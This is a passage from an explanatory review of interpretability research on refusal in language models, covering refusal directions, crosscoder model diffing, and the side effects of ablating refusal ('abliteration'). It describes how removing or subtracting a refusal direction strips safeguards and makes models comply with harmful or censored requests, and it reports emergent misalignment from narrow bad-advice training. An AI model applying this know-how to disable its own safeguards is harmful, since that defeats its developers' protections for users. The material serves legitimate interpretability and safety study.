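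The match was weaker in other respects. Across seven datasets, the main axis of the training changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets also subtracted the average from each set and compared the remaining variation. At the last layer, steps towards refusals matched the refusal activations better than control steps did in every dataset. At the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal. The account therefore explains the average direction better than it does the other dimensions of refusal.

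Another problem is that the model already refuses, so a training step that makes it more likely to refuse will tend to use its existing refusal mechanism, wherever that mechanism came from. The match is therefore good evidence that first-token training acts along the refusal direction, but weaker evidence that it created the direction. A low stable rank isn't specific to refusal either. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, and any such difference adds a similar component to every row, which lowers the stable rank.

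Varying the openings is a more direct test. Labunets paired each of 80 harmful requests with a refusal whose opening was drawn from a pool of 1 to 16, and computed the gradients without training the model. Larger pools gave gradients with a higher stable rank. The increase soon levelled off at the last layer but was about twice as large at the middle layer.

For the next experiment, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the instruct model would normally answer, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in nearly equal shares. By the lemma, the stable ranks of these five sets of targets are 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank,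 and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets also compared two copies throughout training, and ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy trained with 8 openings and 37.5 in the copy trained with 16.

Because the copies were trained on the same questions with different refusals, this is the best evidence that wording affects the geometry of refusal. But the copies needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation peaked early and then faded, so the timing of the comparison matters. All the copies also started from a model that already had a refusal direction, so the experiment shows how new refusals join an existing mechanism, which may differ from how the mechanism first forms.

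The evidence comes from one billion-parameter model, small sets of prompts and English text. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the answer, so it leaves out DPO, reinforcement learning and anything the model learns from the rest of the refusal. Labunets also estimated each direction from the same requests used to test its ablation, which makes ablation look as effective as possible.

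If the account holds for larger models, shared wording may be one reason different kinds of refusal share a component. A refusal to help with fraud and a denial of having feelings can both begin with "I" or "As an AI", and training on either would then push the activations in a similar direction. The chemistry experiment did not test this, because it varied the openings but not the reasons for refusing.

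### What different training methods do to the direction

OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, so Labunets could also check at which stage the direction appears. On 60 harmful requests, the base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means vector had almost no effect. The checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all refused nearly every request. The SFT checkpoint's refusal vector already closely matched the final model's, but ablating it removed fewer refusals than ablation did at the later checkpoints.

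The base model's result is hard to interpret because ablation cannot remove refusals that a model doesn't make. Adding the vector would have better tested whether the base model had a usable refusal direction. The stages also differ in their objectives, data and length of training, so the comparison cannot show which of these strengthened the effect of ablation after SFT. The comparison does suggest that later stages mostly keep the direction present after SFT.

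Bhalla and colleagues found similar results in four model families. They trained copies of SFT checkpoints, some with ordinary DPO and others with variants that use interpretability tools to change how much the model learns about a chosen concept. They then steered each copy with the refusal vector from its SFT checkpoint and, separately, with a new vector estimated from the copy. Comparing the two vectors shows whether training has rotated the direction or made the model less responsive to steering.

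The old vector still worked with almost every method, and its effect was usually fairly similar to the new vector's. The exception was amplification forward steering, which steers a model away from a desired concept during training so that the weights come to express it more strongly. After this training, both vectors were less effective at making the model comply. If the refusal direction had only rotated, the new vector should have remained effective. Refusal may instead have become stronger or spread over more dimensions.

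The old refusal vector still worked after ordinary DPO, even though DPO on Olmo 3's preference data had weakened the safeguards. Harmful requests may activate the direction less strongly after DPO, or other changes may keep it from determining the model's answer.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, reached a different result by starting from base models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods:

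- ordinary SFT on harmless instructions and safety examples
- SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without needing a frozen reference model

In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-based SFT. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from about 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers.

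Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not just the data, shapes the refusal direction. Their experiment only partly supports this. The two kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety, but one kind also trained on reasoning text. ORPO needs rejected answers, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. The differences between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from either the objective or the data.

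The first-token account may help explain why reasoning-based SFT differs from SFT and ORPO. A model that always reasons before it answers begins its output with the same marker on harmful and harmless requests, so the first token no longer separates the two. That would fit the finding that, in Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations grew gradually through the layers after reasoning-based SFT but peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO. However, Llama did not always produce visible reasoning, especially on direct harmful requests, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

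The researchers also replaced the outputs of individual components with those from another prompt to see which components affected refusal. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after SFT, and an MLP block had the largest effect after reasoning-based SFT. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three methods. These rankings are less reliable than the comparison of directions. In Gemma, the rankings for SFT and ORPO changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. On 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO checkpoint also refused in one run and complied in another.

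The studies by Bhalla and Nguyen are compatible, because Bhalla and colleagues started from models that already refused and Nguyen and colleagues did not. The first round of refusal training may set the direction, and later rounds may change it little because it already works. The two studies also measured different things. We can't infer from the angle between two directions how well one can replace the other, and in the work of Joad and colleagues, directions at wide angles to each other had similar effects on the refusal rate.

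### Refusal in base models

First-token training explains why the changes point in a common direction, but not why a trained model still answers harmless requests. The model would refuse everything if training pushed it towards "I'm sorry" on every request. Because the training data also contains ordinary answers, the model has to learn to connect refusal to something that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It would have less to learn if the base model already represented that distinction.

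Base models do seem to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompts already separate in a base model along the refusal direction of its instruct version. This shows that the information is present, though not that the base model uses it to refuse.

Some base models also refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their instruct versions, formatting each as a conversation between a user and an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the instruct models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Qi and colleagues had reported refusals by two other base models earlier in 2024.

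Kissane and colleagues then tested whether base and instruct models refuse by the same mechanism. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the instruct model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more often, even on harmless requests. Ablating the refusal direction removed almost all of the base model's own refusals. The researchers conclude that post-training reinforced a mechanism that these two models had already acquired.

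Both models are newer than ChatGPT, so their pre-training text may include refusals written by chatbots. Commenters on the post added that developers of recent base models filter the pre-training text and sometimes include synthetic data or instructions with answers. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment, describes both. A "base" model like this has in effect been partly trained as an assistant.

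The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release, but it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its instruct version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The base model's refusal direction often produced claims of not understanding or not being able to help. Ablating the refusal direction did not work on the base model. It worked on Vicuna with Vicuna's own direction, but not with the base model's. In this case, post-training seems to have added a new mechanism or substantially changed the old one, though LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model whose answers were often poor in general.

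In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reports also testing Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that it was unable to comply. One commenter noted that human-written text contains many assistants who turn down improper requests. A base model may therefore refuse because it predicts what such a character would say. This fits Zhong and Li's finding that refusal in instruct models depends on how the model represents the assistant's character.

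Du and colleagues' results at first seem to contradict this continuity. They estimated refusal directions in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and in two post-trained versions, and found that the base direction had very low cosine similarity to the other two. They then applied the directions across models. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that each model refused.

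| Model tested | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused, direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
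| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction. Yet adding the base direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the base and SFT models must have something in common. The base direction also worked poorly in the base model, where ablating it lowered the refusal rate only from 21% to 17%. A model that answers most harmful requests gives a poor estimate of a refusal direction, because its average activation on those requests reflects their topic more than any decision to refuse. Some of the failed transfer may therefore come from a bad estimate rather than a changed mechanism.

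The Tulu 3 project and Meta separately trained the SFT and instruct models in this table, respectively, from the same base model. The SFT direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and ablating it removed most of the instruct model's refusals of harmful ones. The two training processes therefore produced directions with partly interchangeable effects. This could be because both models inherited the same distinctions from the base model, or because their training data contained similar refusals.

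Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to instruct models in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the same two models in which Kissane and colleagues found that the instruct direction works in the base model. The findings are compatible if refusal training strengthens a mechanism already in the base model and also adds new components. The instruct direction would then include enough of the old mechanism to control the base model, but the base direction would miss much of what the instruct model uses.

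Refusal training therefore seems to build on distinctions learned in pre-training and, in some models, on an existing tendency to refuse. The training data and method affect the resulting direction. Side effects of refusal training are harder to identify because some base models already refuse. If a base model and its instruct version avoid a subject equally often, both may do so because of refusals learned in pre-training.

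## Comparing models before and after training

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training to find what changed. It can reveal side effects that behavioural tests miss, because those tests only cover what someone thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to the way software developers review a new version of a program by reading only the changes. One difference they found between two models was a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not known about.

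Comparing refusal directions across training stages is the simplest form of model diffing, but it is limited because researchers have to choose in advance to study refusal.

### The angle between two directions

Researchers test whether a direction has moved by computing the difference-in-means vector on the same prompts in both models and taking the cosine between the two vectors. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the base and post-trained refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. A general drift of the activations is unlikely to explain this, because the truth direction barely moved.

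The cosine between refusal directions measured before and after training can be below 1 even if training changed nothing, because the direction also depends on the prompts used to estimate it. Joad and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.70 between refusal directions estimated from two different datasets in the same model, although resampling one dataset hardly changed the direction. A cosine of 0.7 between two models' refusal directions is therefore hard to interpret unless both were estimated from the same prompts.

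The angle can also change because a model refuses more, even if no representation has moved. Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic of harmful requests and the second represents refusal. A base model that rarely refuses might have the difference vector (1, 0.2), and its instruct version (1, 2). The cosine between these vectors is 0.61, even though the directions for topic and refusal are the same in both models.

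Nor does a changed angle show a changed computation. Suppose one layer writes a signal of strength s along a direction d, and a later layer reads it with a vector w. The later layer receives

w · (s d) = s (w · d)

If d and w both change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) during training, the cosine between the old and new d is 0, but the later layer still receives s. If only w changes, the cosine is 1, but the later layer receives nothing.

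The cosine also ignores the vectors' lengths, so Nguyen and colleagues compared those as well. They divided each length by the model's average activation length at that layer so that larger activations wouldn't look like a stronger refusal signal. The angles between the directions varied by layer. In Gemma, the directions from all three training methods moved closer together in the middle layers and then apart again, while in Qwen only those from SFT and ORPO did.

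The same cautions apply when researchers track the angle between two different directions, such as one for safety and one for attributing minds. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a direction differently after training.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder searches for changes without a direction chosen in advance. Researchers run the same text through both models and record, at one layer, a pair of activations for each token, h(base) and h(inst). An encoder turns the pair into a single sparse code, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

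fⱼ = max(0, pⱼ · h(base) + qⱼ · h(inst) + cⱼ)

The number fⱼ is the activity of feature j, and the crosscoder learns the vectors pⱼ and qⱼ and the constant cⱼ. Most entries of the code are zero for any given token. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same code, each with its own vector for every feature:

ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

ĥ(inst) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(inst) + constant

The standard loss combines the two reconstruction errors with a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

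loss = ½ ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖ + ½ ‖h(inst) − ĥ(inst)‖ + μ Σ fⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(inst)‖ )

The constant μ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature helps to rebuild only the instruct model's activations, its base decoder vector costs something and contributes nothing, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Δⱼ = ½ ( 1 + ( ‖dⱼ(inst)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖ ) / max( ‖dⱼ(inst)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖ ) )

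A feature with Δ near 1 appears only in the instruct model, one near 0 only in the base model, and one near 0.5 in both.

Suppose that for some token h(base) is (3, 0) and h(inst) is (3, 2). A crosscoder could rebuild both exactly with two features. Feature A has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models and an activity of 3. Feature B has the vector (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the instruct model, with an activity of 2. The reconstruction errors are zero, and the penalty is μ times

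3 · (1 + 1) + 2 · (0 + 1) = 8

The relative norms are ½(1 + 0) = 0.5 for A and ½(1 + 1) = 1 for B. The crosscoder therefore classes A as shared and B as specific to the instruct model. Researchers can read the texts that activate B to find out what it represents.

### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the standard crosscoder loss can make a shared feature look new.

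In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose it contributes 2 to the instruct activation and 0.5 to the base activation, and that each reconstruction also has an unrelated error of 3 at right angles to the feature. Let μ be 0.1. The loss for the base model is ½ · 3 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 1.55 with the feature included and ½ · √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.52 without it. Since the loss is lower without the feature, the base decoder vector shrinks to zero. For the instruct model, the loss is 1.70 with the feature and about 1.80 without it, so the feature stays. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model also has the feature.

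In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. Feature A in the earlier example could become one feature with the vector (1, 0) only in the base model and another with (1, 0) only in the instruct model, both with an activity of 3. The reconstructions are the same, and so is the penalty:

3 · (1 + 0) + 3 · (0 + 1) = 6 = 3 · (1 + 1)

The loss gives no reason to prefer the single shared feature, but the split version suggests that training removed one concept and added another.

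To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and ask how much of it the base activations contain. They find the multiple β of the feature's instruct contribution, fⱼdⱼ(inst), that best fits the base activations, do the same for the instruct activations, and take the ratio:

ν = β(base) / β(inst)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the instruct model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The researchers also compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and for its reconstruction error. After shrinkage, the feature is still in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after decoupling it is in the base model's reconstruction, under other features.

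They then changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. BatchTopK removes the penalty on decoder lengths, so training no longer pushes a weak base vector to zero. Instead, it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of these activations instead of one, so training favors a single shared feature.

The table shows how many features each version classified as specific to the later model, and what share of those were misclassified because they were also substantially present in the earlier model (ν above 0.6).

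| Models compared | Standard penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruct | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and instruct | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B instruct, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

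Besides shortening the list, BatchTopK yielded more features that passed a strict test of specificity (both ratios below 0.2). Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each Gemma crosscoder, and 301 of the BatchTopK features passed, compared with 13 from the standard version.

The standard Gemma crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and an instruct-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. Post-training may sometimes keep a representation but change the contexts in which the model uses it.

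### What post-training added to Gemma

Minder and colleagues tested whether the features they found account for the instruct model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, swapped in the instruct model's version of chosen features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the instruct model. They then measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the instruct model's usual ones.

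Swapping in every feature closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first few tokens. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens, while the lower half closed only 6%. With the standard penalty, features with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones.

Many of the 134 instruct-only features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to hostile remarks about a nationality. Another responds to stereotypes about nationality or gender but not to the bomb request, and a third responds to sensitive content in general. A fourth becomes active after the model has refused, even if the question was as harmless as where Paris is, so it seems to track the refusal itself rather than harm in the request.

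Other features correspond to reasons for not answering that are unrelated to harm. One is active when the user asks for information the model cannot access, such as yesterday's baseball result, another when a request is missing information, and two when the user makes a false statement. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have partly separate representations.

One feature responds to personal questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, especially when they concern Gemma itself. Its activity was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" It is a plausible place to look for side effects on how a model describes itself, but it is also one of the least specific of the 134 features. Its ratio for the reconstructed part of the activations was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the feature for harmful instructions, so the base model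 probably already had much of this feature.

The researchers steered Gemma along two of the refusal features while it answered "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions, it declined, citing the complexity of cheese-making and the safety precautions it needs. With the stereotype feature, it warned against harmful generalisations about people. Both times, it then discussed making cheese anyway. The two features influence the reason Gemma gives, though this was tested on only one prompt. For the personal-question feature, the only evidence is which texts activate it, so its effect on the answer is unknown.

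About 40% of the instruct-only features are active mainly on formatting tokens, where Zhao and colleagues had found that much of the refusal signal forms. Replacing the base model's activations with the instruct model's at only those tokens closed the gap about as well as the upper half of the features did.

### Narrow fine-tuning

The two rows of zeros in the table show a weakness of BatchTopK. Medical training and further reinforcement learning must have changed something, but the crosscoder found no features specific to the later models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training objective. A crosscoder reduces its loss mostly by reconstructing common features that both models share, so it seldom uses any of its limited number of features to represent a rare or small change.

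Suppose the original model's activation is (3, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 0.3). A crosscoder that ignores the second coordinate misses only about 1% of the fine-tuned activation's squared length, but that 1% contains the entire difference between the two activations.

Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a loss for the difference itself. With a and b for the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and D(orig) and D(ft) for matrices holding their decoder vectors, the extra term is

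delta loss = ‖ (b − a) − ( D(ft) − D(orig) ) z ‖²

Here z is the sparse code with the shared features set to zero. Kassem and colleagues reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features, which help reconstruct the activations but cannot account for the difference between them. They also have both models answer the same general prompts and run all the answers through both models, which produces text on which they are more likely to differ.

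They tried the method on ten "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately given a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word to protect. For each model, they used steering to test the three features with the most lopsided decoder norms. The method found a working feature in all ten models, while the best of the other crosscoder variants did so in six.

Some of these models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In these models, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature that controlled the bad behaviour and another associated with refusal. The refusal feature was most active on harmful requests followed by explicit refusals. Adding it made the model decline even harmless questions, and subtracting it suppressed refusals. Kassem and colleagues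 conclude that training on bad advice also changes the refusal mechanism.

However, adding the refusal feature had the same effect in the original model, so the steering result is not evidence that training changed the feature. Any model that refuses has directions like this. The evidence for a change is that the feature's decoder norm differs between the two models, and a steering test cannot confirm that change. Similarly, in the model trained to protect a secret word, one of the two main features made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse. Training that never mentions safety may therefore still alter refusal.

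Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as a case where the method finds no working feature, which would normally be called a miss. Usually only the highest-ranked of the three candidates had a systematic effect, so a researcher who didn't know the quirk would still have to test and discard most of the candidates.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This shows that the method does not produce large differences where none exist, but the test was easy because identical copies have identical activations. A copy fine-tuned on neutral text would be a harder and more useful control.

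### Models from different families

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models that do not come from the same base model. Such models split text into different tokens and have activations of different sizes, so they first matched corresponding stretches of text. They also divided the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into shared features, features that could reconstruct only model A's activations, and features that could reconstruct only model B's. In a toy problem with known concepts, this crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives.

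The table lists the exclusive features that bear most directly on refusal and censorship. The researchers tested each by steering.

| Model with the feature | Compared with | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers closer to Chinese Communist Party positions | Less censored answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Propaganda-like answers | Less censored answers |
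| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusals of harmless requests on copyright grounds | Fewer copyright refusals |

Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. The refusal and the propaganda seem to depend on the same feature. A test that only counted refusals would miss this. On 30 prompts, steering had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

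Adding the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse, on copyright grounds, to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it led the model to answer requests for texts it would normally refuse to produce, but the texts were mostly made up and its answers became much less coherent.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. They then steered one model with the feature and the other with its mapped version, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The censorship and copyright features got the highest score for exclusivity. Low similarity could also mean that the map was poor. The researchers point out that it shows only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to this representation of the concept, not that it lacks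 the concept.

The method works best for finding candidates. Most features it classed as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The general censorship feature in Qwen appeared in all three training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, but narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two. The comparison also cannot show where a feature came from, because Qwen and Llama differ in their pre-training as well as their refusal training. The researchers make no claim about which produced the censorship.

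### Changes that diffing misses

These crosscoders each examine a middle layer of the model, where activations depend only on the text and the weights of earlier layers. If training changed only the later layers, the two models would have identical activations at that point, and even a perfect crosscoder would show no difference. Patching experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these crosscoders could miss changes that affect refusal. In all three of their models, replacing activations affected refusal most in the late layers.

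A crosscoder misses some information even at the layer it examines. Minder and colleagues' tests on Gemma swapped in different parts of the instruct model's activations to see how much of the gap between the base and instruct models' outputs each part closed. Over whole answers, the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all of its features did. The features did much better on the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin, so the crosscoder may be more reliable for studying refusal than for studying effects that develop over a long answer.

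Training can also change the connections between features. If a model still represents fear in the same way, but a later layer no longer uses that representation when the model describes itself, the fear feature will look shared and unchanged. Suppression can take this form, so comparing features is a poor way to find the side effect that matters most for a model's reports about itself. Minder and colleagues also focused on features that appear only in the instruct model, and left largely unexplored those that training might have weakened or removed.

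Comparing circuit components can sometimes reveal changes in how a model uses the components it has. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same attention head in three trained versions of Llama had a measured effect on refusal of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-based SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. But a comparison can miss the cause of a change if researchers look at the wrong components. Du and colleagues compared "entropy neurons", which help regulate how confident a model's predictions are, and found nearly the same ones before and after post-training, so these neurons could not explain why the models differed in confidence.

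Diffing also cannot separate the effects of refusal training from those of the rest of post-training. The new features in Gemma include ones for jokes, summaries and the length of the requested answer, as well as refusal. A feature for personal questions could come from training the model to decline them, from training it to give its name and developer, or from conversations in which users ask about the assistant.

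A better comparison would examine the internals of two models like those in *Tulu 3*, one trained with safety data and one without, but none of these crosscoder studies did so. The two models would probably differ far less than a base model and its instruct version, so a standard crosscoder might find nothing. A method designed for narrow changes, such as Delta-Crosscoder, would be a better choice.

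## Testing for side effects by removing the refusal direction

Comparing a model before and after training can show what changed inside it, but not whether refusal is suppressing some other ability. To test that, researchers usually measure how well an instruct model does on a task unrelated to refusing, then ablate the refusal direction and measure again. If the score changes, they attribute the difference to refusal.

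Suppose an instruct model calls 20% of the sarcastic remarks in a test sarcastic, and 70% after researchers ablate its refusal direction. They might conclude that refusal training had suppressed the model's ability to recognise sarcasm. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The direction carries refusal and little else.
- Ablating it removes whatever part of refusal affects answers about sarcasm.
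- The higher score reflects better recognition of sarcasm, and not just a greater readiness to call things sarcastic.
- The ablated model answers as it would have if nobody had trained it to refuse.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because ablation changes a finished model while the conclusion is about what training did.

### Ablating refusal and never training it

Let F be a model's score on the sarcasm test, and let "retrained" stand for a model that went through the same training without any refusal examples. Then

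effect of ablation = F(ablated) − F(instruct)

effect of leaving out refusal training = F(retrained) − F(instruct)

The gain from ablation equals the loss from refusal training only if the ablated model gets the same score as the model retrained without refusal training. If the retrained model scored 25%, refusal training would account for only 5 of the 50 points that ablation added.

Ablation can have the larger effect because it removes more than refusal training added. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests already differ from harmless ones along the refusal direction in base models. Ablation removes this variation, which a model that never learned to refuse would still have. The other 45 points could therefore come from something the model learned in pre-training, or from post-training examples unrelated to refusal.

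Ablation can also miss an effect. If the retrained model scored 70% and ablation left the instruct model at 20%, refusal training would have weakened the ability in a way that ablation does not undo. In a small example from Llama 3 8B, the model's description of its own refusals survived ablation. Ablation had removed nearly all of the model's refusals, but when Arditi and colleagues asked which of five requests it would reject, its answer listed the same three as the original model's, with an incoherent reason for one of them.

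Some refusal may also survive ablation. Joad and colleagues showed that ablating a direction derived from one kind of request often leaves refusals of other kinds in place. They also cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which become active only when earlier refusal features are suppressed. If such features compensate for the ablation, the test score may hardly change even though the ablated direction normally affects it.

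### Checkpoints, retraining and helpful-only models

Some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can see, without altering the model, when an ability appears or fades. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to study whether a model can detect when researchers add the vector for some concept, such as bread, to its activations. The model could not distinguish these trials from ordinary ones after SFT, but it could to a modest degree after DPO. The DPO data covers far more than refusals, so researchers cannot tell from the timing which examples mattered.

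Retraining without one kind of data is more informative. The researchers repeated the DPO stage with 5,000 preference pairs, starting from the SFT checkpoint. They scored each model by how often it reported an added concept when one was present, minus how often it reported one when none was. This difference was 14.4 percentage points with all kinds of data and 11.5 without the safety data, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points. If the safety data had been reducing detection, leaving it out should have increased the difference.

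Ablating the refusal direction in the finished OLMo model, by contrast, widened the gap by up to 14.6 points, though by almost nothing on average when the added vector was weak. Both results can be right, because the SFT checkpoint had already learned to refuse before the retraining began. To measure the full effect of refusal training, researchers would have to leave refusals out of every stage after pre-training.

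A helpful-only model is an assistant whose developers did not train it to refuse. It would be a good comparison for a model that refuses if both shared a base model and all other training data. The ablation studies described here compare the ablated model with the original instruct model instead. The Tulu 3 model trained without safety data comes close to helpful-only, but its developers did not examine its internals.

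Even a helpful-only model may refuse sometimes, since some base models do. Its developers may also have trained it to comply with requests that other assistants decline. This extra training could have side effects of its own, so a difference between the two models would not necessarily come from refusal training.

### What else ablation changes

The main evidence that removing the refusal direction has few side effects comes from benchmarks run by Arditi and colleagues. Across their 13 models, scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score in school mathematics dropped from 48.1 to 41.8. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

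The researchers had selected directions partly for having little effect on harmless prompts, but they measured that effect only at the first token of the answer, so a selected direction could still affect later tokens. They also had each original model answer 100 harmless instructions and measured how well its ablated version predicted those answers. The loss rose in all 13 models, by 3% to 36%. Some increase is expected because the original model wrote the answers, but the range shows that ablation disturbs some models much more than others.

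The drop on TruthfulQA may mean that refusing a request and correcting a false premise rely partly on the same mechanism. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally objects that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. After ablation, it suggested reasons for the secrecy. However, an ablated Llama 3 70B still explained that the Earth is not flat when asked for proof that it is.

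Arditi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which TruthfulQA scores fell after fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can therefore cause the drop as well as ablation, though Wollschläger and colleagues made the drop from ablation smaller by optimising the direction they removed.

Harder tests may reveal more damage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ablation generally lowered their scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning problems, which the paper interprets as partial entanglement between refusal and general ability. The result does not contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding, because the ablated direction came from activations during the reasoning and had a low cosine similarity with the one from the end of the prompt.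 "The refusal direction" can therefore refer to different vectors with different side effects.

Benchmarks also miss changes in how a model tends to judge questions with no clear right answer. Fafuła (2026) tested for such changes using share prices in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a common name for permanently removing a refusal direction). A Gemma model, a Qwen model and an ablated version of each read identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw, covering 18 weeks, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall. None of the models refused the task.

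The ablated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If refusal training simply made models cautious, ablation should have made both more confident.

Fafuła calls the changes "pure side effect", since there was no refusal to remove. They are side effects of ablation rather than of refusal training. All 21,600 predictions came from the two original models and their ablated versions, so the experiment cannot show whether refusal training had made the models pessimistic, or whether other disturbances of the same size would also have made them optimistic. The study is a draft by one independent researcher and needs replication.

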